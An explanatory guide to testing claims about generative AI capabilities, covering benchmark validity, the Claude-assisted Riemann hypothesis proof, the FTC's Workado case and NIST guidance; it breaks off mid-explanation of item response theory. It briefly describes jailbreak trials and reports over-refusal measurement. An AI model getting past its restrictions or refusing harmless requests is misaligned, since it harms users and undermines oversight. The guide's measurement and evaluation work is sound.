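# How to test claims about what generative AI models can do

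## What a capability claim says and what would test it

A capability claim is a statement that a particular AI model or system can, usually does, or cannot perform some kind of task under stated conditions. Developers make such claims when they release a model, vendors make them about products that are often built on someone else's model, and critics make them about what the technology cannot do. To decide which claims to believe, buyers, regulators and researchers need to know what test each claim would have to pass.

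A generative model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that a developer has trained on examples until it can produce new text, images, sound or video. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. It usually chooses each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Customers mostly use the model as part of a system, which also includes its prompts (the instructions it receives), tools, filters and interface.

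The usual way to test a model is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items and a rule for scoring the answers. An item is one question or task, and a trial is one attempt by the model at one item. The grader is whatever determines whether an answer is right. It can be a check for an exact match with a stored answer, a software test, a person, or another model. If the model tries each of 200 items five times and the grader accepts 760 of the 1,000 answers, the score is 76%.

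Developers publish scores for their own models, so outsiders do much of the checking. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union share their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide, *Best Practice*, is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build.

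A score of 76% measures performance on those 200 items. People mostly want to know about a broader ability, such as mathematical reasoning. Evaluators call an ability like this, which nobody can observe directly, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. It is low, for instance, in a reasoning test whose answers the model could have memorized. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. A model that does well on tidy exam questions may do badly on customers' rambling emails. A test's reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. A benchmark on which an unchanged model scores 76% one day and 61% the next has low reliability. People also speak of a model's reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds at the same task.

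### The six parts of a claim

Suppose a software company advertises that its assistant "answers 90% of tax questions correctly". Before anyone can test this claim, somebody has to specify six details that it leaves out.

1. Which system version. Vendors can replace the model under an unchanged product name, and a new prompt or search tool can move the results too. A score describes the version that the evaluator ran.
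2. Which population of tasks. Say the assistant gets 95% of simple questions right and 40% of hard ones. If four in five customers ask simple questions, its score on their questions is 84%. On a benchmark split evenly between simple and hard, the same assistant scores 67.5%.
3. Which conditions. These include the tools, the prompts, the budget of time and computing, and any human help. An accountant who quietly rewords each question before it reaches the assistant is part of what produced the score.
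4. Which measure. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates cares about recall, the share of good applicants that the software picks out. One who wants to filter out weak candidates cares about precision, the share of its picks who are in fact good. A product can do well on either and badly on the other.
5. Compared with what. A score of 10% could be dismal or remarkable, depending on what people, older models or blind guessing achieve on the same items.
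6. How certain. Eighteen right answers out of 20 and 1,800 out of 2,000 both make 90%, and the smaller test leaves far more room for luck.

With the blanks filled, the advertisement might say that the March version of the assistant, with web search on and no human editing, correctly answered 84% of 2,000 questions drawn at random from those customers sent that month. It would add that two accountants judged the answers, that the firm's own staff scored 88%, and that the margin of error was about two points. A stranger could check that claim. The International Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in operational terms, and to state what the definition leaves out, before they run any tests.

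### Four kinds of claim and the evidence each needs

A claim that a model can do something needs one verified success. A recent example comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, and it bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

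The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to establish four things. The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. The theorem it proved had to match the vetted statement, which two independent comparison tools confirmed. The steps had to be valid, and several proof checkers accepted them, including some written by third parties in different programming languages. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) also reported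 that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means the conclusion had not been added as an assumption.

Few graders are this good. A grader can fail by marking the wrong question or by accepting an answer that relies on a trick, and the communities guarded against both.

They certified only the proof, though, and congratulated Alpöge without mentioning Claude. The main evidence for Claude's share is Alpöge's own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge wrote that he "guided us to the right situation" and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a related result that OpenAI had announced. So "it can" is settled under conditions that included an expert in the field, about six weeks of joint work and a helpful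 result from a rival company.

The proof does not establish a success rate. Anthropic had tried Claude on the same problem that summer, and *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an unreleased research version "didn't succeed", though it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and according to Scientific American, Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. The one failure and one success cannot be combined into a 50% success rate, because the conditions differed and a rate would have to include unannounced attempts. A system with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), so a single success is compatible with a very low success rate. The proof also reveals little about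 other kinds of work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The claim "it usually does" needs a success rate measured over a representative sample. To show that Claude usually proves open conjectures, an evaluator would list the conjectures in advance, draw some at random, give each the same tools and help, and report the failures along with the successes. Famous successes picked afterward don't establish a rate, however many there are. A model that scores 80% may succeed on every item four times in five, or it may always succeed on four-fifths of the items and never on the rest. Trying again helps a user who can recognize a wrong answer only in the first case, and an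 evaluator who runs one trial per item can't tell the two cases apart.

"It is better than X" needs a fair comparison. Suppose one model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its tries and a rival solves it on 50%. If the weaker model gets ten independent tries at each problem and the evaluator counts any success, it scores 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while the rival scores 50% with one try. The International Network holds that scoring has to be the same for every model in a comparison, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings. An evaluator measuring what each model can do may have to prompt each one in the way that suits it, since a poor result with one prompt is weak evidence of how the model would do with a better one.

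"It cannot" is the hardest of the four claims to support, because a single success refutes it. Some such claims follow from how the model is set up, as when a model with no connection to the outside world cannot look up today's share prices. Most rest on observed failures, which are weak evidence unless somebody has tried seriously to get a success. A model that succeeds on 5% of its trials with a suitable prompt will still fail twenty times in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With a poor prompt or too small a budget, it might fail every time. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and budget until a test shows what the model can do.

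Someone who took Anthropic's summer attempt as proof that Claude could not help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have been wrong within about three months. Expert opinion was no more reliable. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to 2035 just before the announcement.

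Gary Marcus (2026) made a narrower claim that has not been refuted. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he wrote that "as far as I can tell" current AI could not have found the proof on its own, and pointed to the extensive guidance that Alpöge gave. The guidance is good evidence that Claude did not find the proof alone, but it doesn't show that Claude could not have. Testing that would require giving Claude a comparable budget and no help from a mathematician. The summer attempt comes closest to such a test, but it favors Marcus only slightly, because by Scientific American's account the model quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to the easier question. Marcus may well be right, but the evidence supports only the claim that AI had not found a proof on its own by a given date, with a given amount of effort.

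### A commercial claim: the Workado case

Most capability claims are more modest than this and are made about products for sale. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and for about a year it sold a $49 monthly subscription. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, charged that the figure was false or unsubstantiated.

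The detector is a classifier, which sorts text into two classes, not a generative model. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because advertisements for them also use a percentage measured on one kind of task to promote them for another.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, built and trained the model behind Workado's product. They made it for an undergraduate thesis, to detect machine-written academic text, and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose.

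The students had tested their model on both academic and non-academic text and published the results. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023) lists an accuracy of 98.2% on academic text. The FTC found that their best accuracy on a non-academic mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and that the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado relied on the academic result and ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

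| Part of the claim | What Workado advertised | What the evidence covered |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Its own AI Content Detector | The students' academic detector, which Workado had not altered |
| Population of tasks | Text from people or from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others, chiefly marketing and plain prose | For the 98.3%, academic text only; ChatGPT wrote all the AI text used in training |
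| Conditions | Customers paste in their own writing and get a verdict on each sentence | Prepared datasets, separate from the training data |
| Measure | Accuracy: the share of all texts classified correctly | Accuracy, and separately the share of AI-written texts caught |
| Comparison | "One of the most trusted" detectors | No test against other products that the FTC mentions |
| Certainty | A figure to the tenth of a percent, with no margin | No test by Workado under its customers' conditions |

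The two low figures measure different things, but the FTC has not always distinguished between them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) and an FTC press release give the 53% as an accuracy rate, while the complaint gives it as a detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that the model identified.

If both figures come from one test in which half the texts were AI-written, the model must have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. The tool's overall accuracy then depends on the mix of texts. A marketer who submits only AI-written copy will find it right 53% of the time, and the complaint's comparison to a coin toss refers to this user. A teacher who uses the same tool on a pile of essays, one in ten of them AI-written, will find it right about 92% of the time, but labelling every essay human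 would be right 90% of the time. Anyone quoting the tool's accuracy therefore has to state the mix of texts and the alternative it is compared with.

Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, forbids the company to make any claim about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as yielding accurate and reliable results. The evidence must be scientific if experts in the field would expect that. It must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", both when Workado first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. Under such a rule,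 a vendor of generative models probably couldn't use last year's score to support a claim about this year's model.

Workado must also keep the records that would let someone else judge the evidence. They include:

- the test protocols and the reasons for choosing the measures
- the test data, where they came from and how many texts of each class they contain
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
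- the reasoning for why the test data suit the product's expected use
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, tables that set the true class of each text against the model's verdict.

A confusion matrix would have shown the 53.2% and the 74.5% separately, and it would have been hard to argue in writing that research abstracts are a fair sample of marketing copy. The company must also keep contrary evidence, including customer complaints.

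The order sets no minimum number of test texts or minimum accuracy for the product. It leaves both to the field's standards, so its effectiveness depends on them. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The Commission declined because, it said, the order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. The order binds only Workado, for at least 20 years. For broader guidance on generative AI, organizations can turn to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Generative AI Profile, which calls for "empirically validated methods" but does not define them.

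## What NIST AI 600-1 asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and standards. In July 2024 it published NIST AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. NIST calls the guide a profile because it adapts a broader guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), to one technology. Both guides are voluntary.

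The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern (setting policies and assigning responsibilities), Map (working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong), Measure (testing), and Manage (acting on the results). The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, among them confabulation (confident false answers), leaks of private data, and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then lists a little over 200 suggested actions, each with a code such as MS-2.3-002, which is the second action under the subcategory Measure 2.3.

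NIST wrote the profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the profile on its website. The revocation changed little for users because the profile had always been voluntary.

The framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In a briefing on March 27, NIST (2026) still listed the new version as future work. On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. gHale (2026) reports in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* that the draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, focuses more on generative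 AI, and is open for comment until February 8, 2027.

The profile's codes refer to those subcategories, so they should still fit the new version. Some of the profile's content may not last as long, because three of its twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) overlap with topics that the White House wants removed from the framework. The action on capability claims doesn't depend on any of those three risks.

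### The action on capability claims

MS-2.3-002 reads, in full, "Evaluate claims of model capabilities using empirically validated methods." NIST doesn't define "empirically validated" or use the phrase anywhere else in the profile.

The action's wording favors a strict reading, in which there must be evidence that the test measures the ability in question, because "validated" describes the methods. Several nearby actions also support this reading. On a looser reading, an evaluator could comply just by running the model and counting the right answers.

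Measure 2.3, the subcategory that contains the action, calls for measuring performance under conditions similar to deployment. Workado's 98.3% would fall short here because it was measured on academic text. MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". A narrow assessment covers only some of the tasks in the claim. A non-systematic one has no plan for which tasks to include or how many attempts to count. An anecdotal one rests on a few striking cases, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

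MS-2.13-001 suggests building "measurement error models" to demonstrate the construct validity of each measure. Such a model describes how the observed score relates to the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose a grading program accepts 95% of right answers and mistakenly accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly will then score 78% (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10), and one that answers 40% correctly will score 44%. The grading errors shrink the gap between the two models from 40 points to 34. An evaluator who has measured the two error rates on a hand-marked sample can recover the true figure by subtracting 0.10 from the score and dividing the result by 0.85.

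That correction deals only with the grader. Construct validity also depends on whether the questions represent the ability being tested, and an evaluator needs other evidence to show that, so NIST seems to expect a lot from error models.

Under MS-4.2-002, organizations evaluate systems in real-world scenarios to find problems that controlled tests miss. To ensure independence, MS-1.3-003 keeps a model's developers from running structured feedback exercises, such as user studies, on that model, but it doesn't mention benchmarks. GV-3.2-001 suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk.

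Together, these actions suggest that a method is empirically validated if there is evidence that it measures the claimed ability on a systematic sample of tasks, with known error and under conditions like those in which the model is used, and if somebody other than the developers has checked the results. But NIST doesn't offer this definition, and a vendor could defend a looser one.

### Weaknesses of existing tests

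In an appendix on testing before release, NIST says that current methods may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. It warns in particular that passing a standardized test written for humans, such as an intelligence test or a professional licensing exam, does not guarantee that a model is valid or reliable in that field. A bar exam tests a small part of a lawyer's work. It is useful because people who can answer its questions can usually also learn to interview a client or negotiate a settlement, but these abilities may not go together in a language model.

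In jailbreak trials, testers write prompts to get around a model's restrictions, keeping those that work and discarding the rest. The successful prompts prove that the model can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

NIST also warns that results from benchmarks and laboratory conditions may not carry over to real-world use. It expects generative AI to widen this gap because small changes in a prompt can change the answer and people use the same model in very different settings.

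These concessions make MS-2.3-002 hard to follow. NIST recommends validated methods, but in the same document calls the science of AI measurement "generally immature" and offers current pre-deployment tests as a stopgap. An organization that followed the strict reading in 2024 would often have found no method that qualified.

NIST's answer includes what it calls structured public feedback, which organizations can use to check whether a system works as intended and to "calibrate and verify traditional measurement methods". If the tax assistant gets 90% on a benchmark but only 70% when customers ask about their own returns, the second result is a reason to distrust the benchmark. Using feedback this way is the closest the profile comes to a procedure for validating a measurement method.

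NIST describes three forms of feedback:

- Participatory engagement collects opinions and experiences through focus groups, small user studies and surveys. It is usually the least structured form, and organizations mostly use it early in development.
- Field testing puts people in a structured setting that imitates deployment. Evaluators observe how people interpret the system's output and what they do next. With large groups, they can estimate how likely a given effect is.
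- Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws, such as false or discriminatory output. Members of the public, specialists or a mixture can do it, sometimes with the help of AI. The results depend on the team's expertise, and NIST wants further analysis of them before they influence decisions.

Field testing is more useful than surveys or red teaming for checking a claim that a system "usually does" something, because it can measure how often the system does it. Surveys record what people think of a system, and red teams search for failures.

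### The actions in order of time

NIST groups its actions by function, which makes it hard to see when an organization should take each one. The table lists the actions most relevant to capability claims in rough chronological order. In the table, "fine-tuning" means further training an existing model on a narrower set of examples, and "retrieval-augmented generation" means that the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

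| Stage | Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | MP-2.3-001 | Compare output with known right answers, using several methods |
| | MP-3.4-004 | Keep tests of human proficiency separate from tests of the system |
| | MS-1.3-003 | Have people outside the development work run feedback exercises |
| | MS-2.3-002 | Evaluate capability claims with empirically validated methods |
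| | MS-2.5-001 | Avoid extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal assessments |
| | MS-2.11-001 | Measure bias with benchmarks that suit the use, and document their limits, including possible overlap with training data |
| | MS-2.13-001 | Model the measurement error of each metric |
| Release decision | GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision |
| | MS-2.3-003 | Give test results to the people who approve the release |
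| | MS-4.2-005 | Verify that feedback results entered into the decision |
| | MG-1.3-001 | Document the trade-offs and consider releasing in stages |
| After release | GV-1.2-002 | Continue internal and external evaluations begun before release |
| | MP-4.1-007, MG-3.1-003 | Test again after fine-tuning or adding retrieval, and for uses that the first tests left out |
| | MP-4.1-008 | Reassess risks in a new domain, and set up warnings of such use |
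| | MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate performance in real-world scenarios |
| | MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or retire models that perform outside set limits |
| | MG-4.1-002 | Monitor the system and check that the monitoring works |

The actions on re-evaluation matter most to companies that build products on someone else's model. Under these actions, a company can treat a developer's published score as a reason to consider a model, but it still has to test its own product. MP-4.1-008 fits Workado's situation fairly well.

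### What the profile leaves open

NIST names the aims of testing without giving sample sizes, pass marks or step-by-step procedures. Action GV-1.3-002, for example, lets the organization choose both the threshold and the size of the test, so a test of 20 questions and a test of 200 are both consistent with it. Suppose a company requires its assistant to get 90% of questions right, and the assistant's true rate is 80%. The assistant will pass the 20-question test by luck about one time in five, but will pass the 200-question test less than one time in a thousand.

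Some of this vagueness is justified because the profile covers every industry and every kind of generative model, and a sample size that suits a legal research tool would make little sense for an image generator. NIST expects organizations to adapt the actions to their own systems. But a vendor can then truthfully advertise that it follows NIST AI 600-1 after a test that statisticians would find unconvincing, so a buyer who hears this claim should ask for the test plan. The FTC's order against Workado has the same gap.

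### The 2026 drafts

NIST has since begun to supply procedures. On January 30, 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

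The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently test AI, and it has three stages:

1. Define the objectives of the evaluation and select benchmarks that meet them.
2. Implement and run the evaluation. This includes designing a protocol that allows fair comparisons, tracking results and looking for bugs.
3. Analyze and report the results. Evaluators quantify the uncertainty, share details of the test, and qualify their claims to match the evidence.

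This draft is much closer to a method than anything in the profile, but it covers only tests that a computer can run and score, and NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective. Comments closed on March 31, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Evaluators use the draft anyway. In July, the International Network referred readers to it for more depth on testing agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

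Related documents cover statistical models for benchmark scores (NIST AI 800-3) and monitoring after release (AI 800-4). In November 2026 the center sought comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST also runs evaluations. Its AITE program, the subject of PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, uses test data that participants have not seen, and its ARIA program studies the effects of AI in use.

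The draft of NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), instead presents a four-stage method that an organization can use to design an assessment around its own goals. TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The finished assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. For the tax assistant, a set of benchmark questions and a trial with accountants could both be Events that supply data on accuracy. This flexibility suits real products better than a fixed benchmark does, but it may make two companies' results hard to compare.

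Two years after telling organizations to use validated methods, NIST asked the public, among other things, how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The comment period ended on October 6, 2026.

### Objections to AI 800-2

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy. It draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five attempts at each task. The study measured whether a system behaves the same way each time, still works when instructions are reworded or technical faults occur, and can predict when it is likely to fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, newly released models became steadily more accurate but improved only marginally on a combined measure of these properties. The researchers call the findings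 preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old.

One request is that NIST make repeated trials a basic requirement. The draft mainly treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Five trials cost about five times as much as one, which matters to the small organizations that automated benchmarks are supposed to help. But anyone who plans to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know whether it fails on the same tasks every time, which takes more than one trial per task. The request is also consistent with NIST's framework, which treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI.

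Eighteen civil-society groups raised a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had used the draft to test whether language models that recommend homes steer buyers toward or away from neighborhoods by race. Its staff read the raw data and found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The groups asked for tests of discrimination, benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, field testing, and monitoring after release. They worded several of these requests as requirements, which NIST cannot impose through voluntary guidance.

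The case for field tests and human review is still strong, and NIST had already recommended both in the 2024 profile. NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. A team could do the other two stages perfectly and still miss racial steering if nobody had decided to test for it.

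## Checking that a benchmark measures the ability it names

A benchmark's name is its developer's description of it, so an evaluator who treats a score as evidence about "mathematical reasoning" or "tax knowledge" needs reasons to believe that description. Those reasons can come from how the developer chose and scored the tasks, and from how the scores compare with those on other tests.

### Building the case

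For the tax assistant, the evaluator first defines the ability narrowly enough that two people would usually agree on whether a question belongs in the test. "Tax knowledge" is too loose, while "correctly answering questions that individuals ask about their own federal returns for the current year" is much better, and it leaves out businesses and state taxes.

The tasks then have to suit the definition. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but customers don't supply four options, and a model that can pick the right deduction from a list may not produce it without one. The tasks also have to cover all the important aspects of the ability, and the degree to which they do is called content validity. A test with questions only about salaries has low content validity here, because many people also have to report rent, dividends or freelance income.

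To choose the questions, the evaluator writes down the task space (the full range of tasks that the definition covers) and samples from it at random, either overall or within each category. The usual shortcut is convenience sampling, which means taking questions that already exist. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle problems with larger numbers.

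Most tasks also require things unrelated to the ability, such as a strict output format. Suppose one model solves 90% of the problems but formats a fifth of those answers wrongly, while another solves 80% and formats them all correctly. If the grader rejects badly formatted answers, the second model scores higher, 80% to 72%, even though it solves fewer problems. An evaluator can test formatting separately, let the model try again, or manually check the program that extracts the answers.

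A benchmark's instructions and scoring rules can lower a model's score even when the model has the ability being tested. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. They told the models to reply with a single word, but 52 of their 1,000 items asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52. The same study counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on a test of hazardous knowledge, so its low score there is poor evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

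Finally, the evaluator compares the scores with other measurements. Convergent validity is the degree to which a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. A model that beats most others on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, should also beat most others on FrontierMath, a harder one. Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test agrees less with tests of other abilities. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if MATH scores tracked geography trivia scores just as closely, there would be little reason to credit models with a specifically mathematical ability.

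Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance. The tax benchmark would have it if the versions that scored higher in March gave customers fewer wrong answers in April.

### What published benchmarks do

Few developers fully justify the claim that their benchmark measures the ability it names. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one.

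Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. 12.3% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling for all their items and another 27.0% used it for some, although the review elsewhere gives 27.0% as the total for both groups. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

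Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, by a lenient count that includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just over a third (35.2%) compared the new benchmark with others on similar abilities, the minimum for checking convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

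These shares are approximate. Two reviewers each coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that score means the reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Coding disagreements could explain a difference of a few points between two shares, but not the gap between 53.4% and 16.0%. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

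Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems.

| Recommendation | What it asks of developers | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test covers and omits, and measure its components separately | Clear definition, but the problems mix reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
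| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills and check the answer extraction | The developers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample from the task space, check the items and vary the wording | Varied starting prompts and human checks, but no reworded questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain any changes and compare results with the original | All the questions are new |
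| Prepare for contamination | Look for test items in training data and keep some items private | No private items; models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistical methods | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyze errors | Find out whether failures come from the ability or from something else | No analysis |
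| Justify construct validity | Connect tasks and scoring to the definition and to real uses | A comparison with earlier datasets, but little on how word problems relate to reasoning in general |

Some researchers conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that it is less clear what a score implies about logical reasoning.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

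Even if a developer follows all eight recommendations, a benchmark's scores may still not behave as its label implies. Desai and colleagues checked this by running their 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen concerned capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 concerned safety, under seven labels that included refusal, bias and privacy. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, grouping benchmarks whose developers described similar aims.

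They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median model, and another four, including bAbI, because formatting problems had distorted the rankings. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

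Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly gave similar results, but safety benchmarks often didn't. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities, and many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A company could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark it reported.

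This doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that need not be correlated, but it is still useful. "Bias" may also be a collection of separate problems. If so, developers should state which of those problems each benchmark covers.

The capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Excluding summarization, the average correlation between benchmarks with different labels was the same, to two decimal places, as between benchmarks with the same label. A model's rank on a knowledge test predicts its rank on a reasoning test about as well as its rank on another reasoning test does.

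The researchers also tested whether individual benchmarks were mislabeled. They compared each benchmark's average correlation, ignoring plus and minus signs, with benchmarks that shared its label and with benchmarks for other abilities. BBQ-accuracy, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks, by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). As a control, they tested OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. It fitted its own label better than any capability label, by at least 0.52.

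The BBQ questions may explain why. In one, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The score can therefore rise as models get better at reasoning, even if their biases stay the same. This matters because BBQ-accuracy was the only bias benchmark the researchers found in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

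The way a benchmark is graded also seems to affect which others it resembles. In a regression that included both factors, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058. This second result is hard to interpret because almost all the model-graded benchmarks concern refusal or over-refusal, so they share a subject as well as a format.

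The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026. But eight of its nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the ninth was in the same direction for both groups.

### Testing for one ability or two

Rankings ignore which items a model got right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes use of this information. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, places the abilities of the test takers and the difficulties of the items on a single scale, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

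P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one point above difficulty and 27% when it is one point below. The evaluator uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

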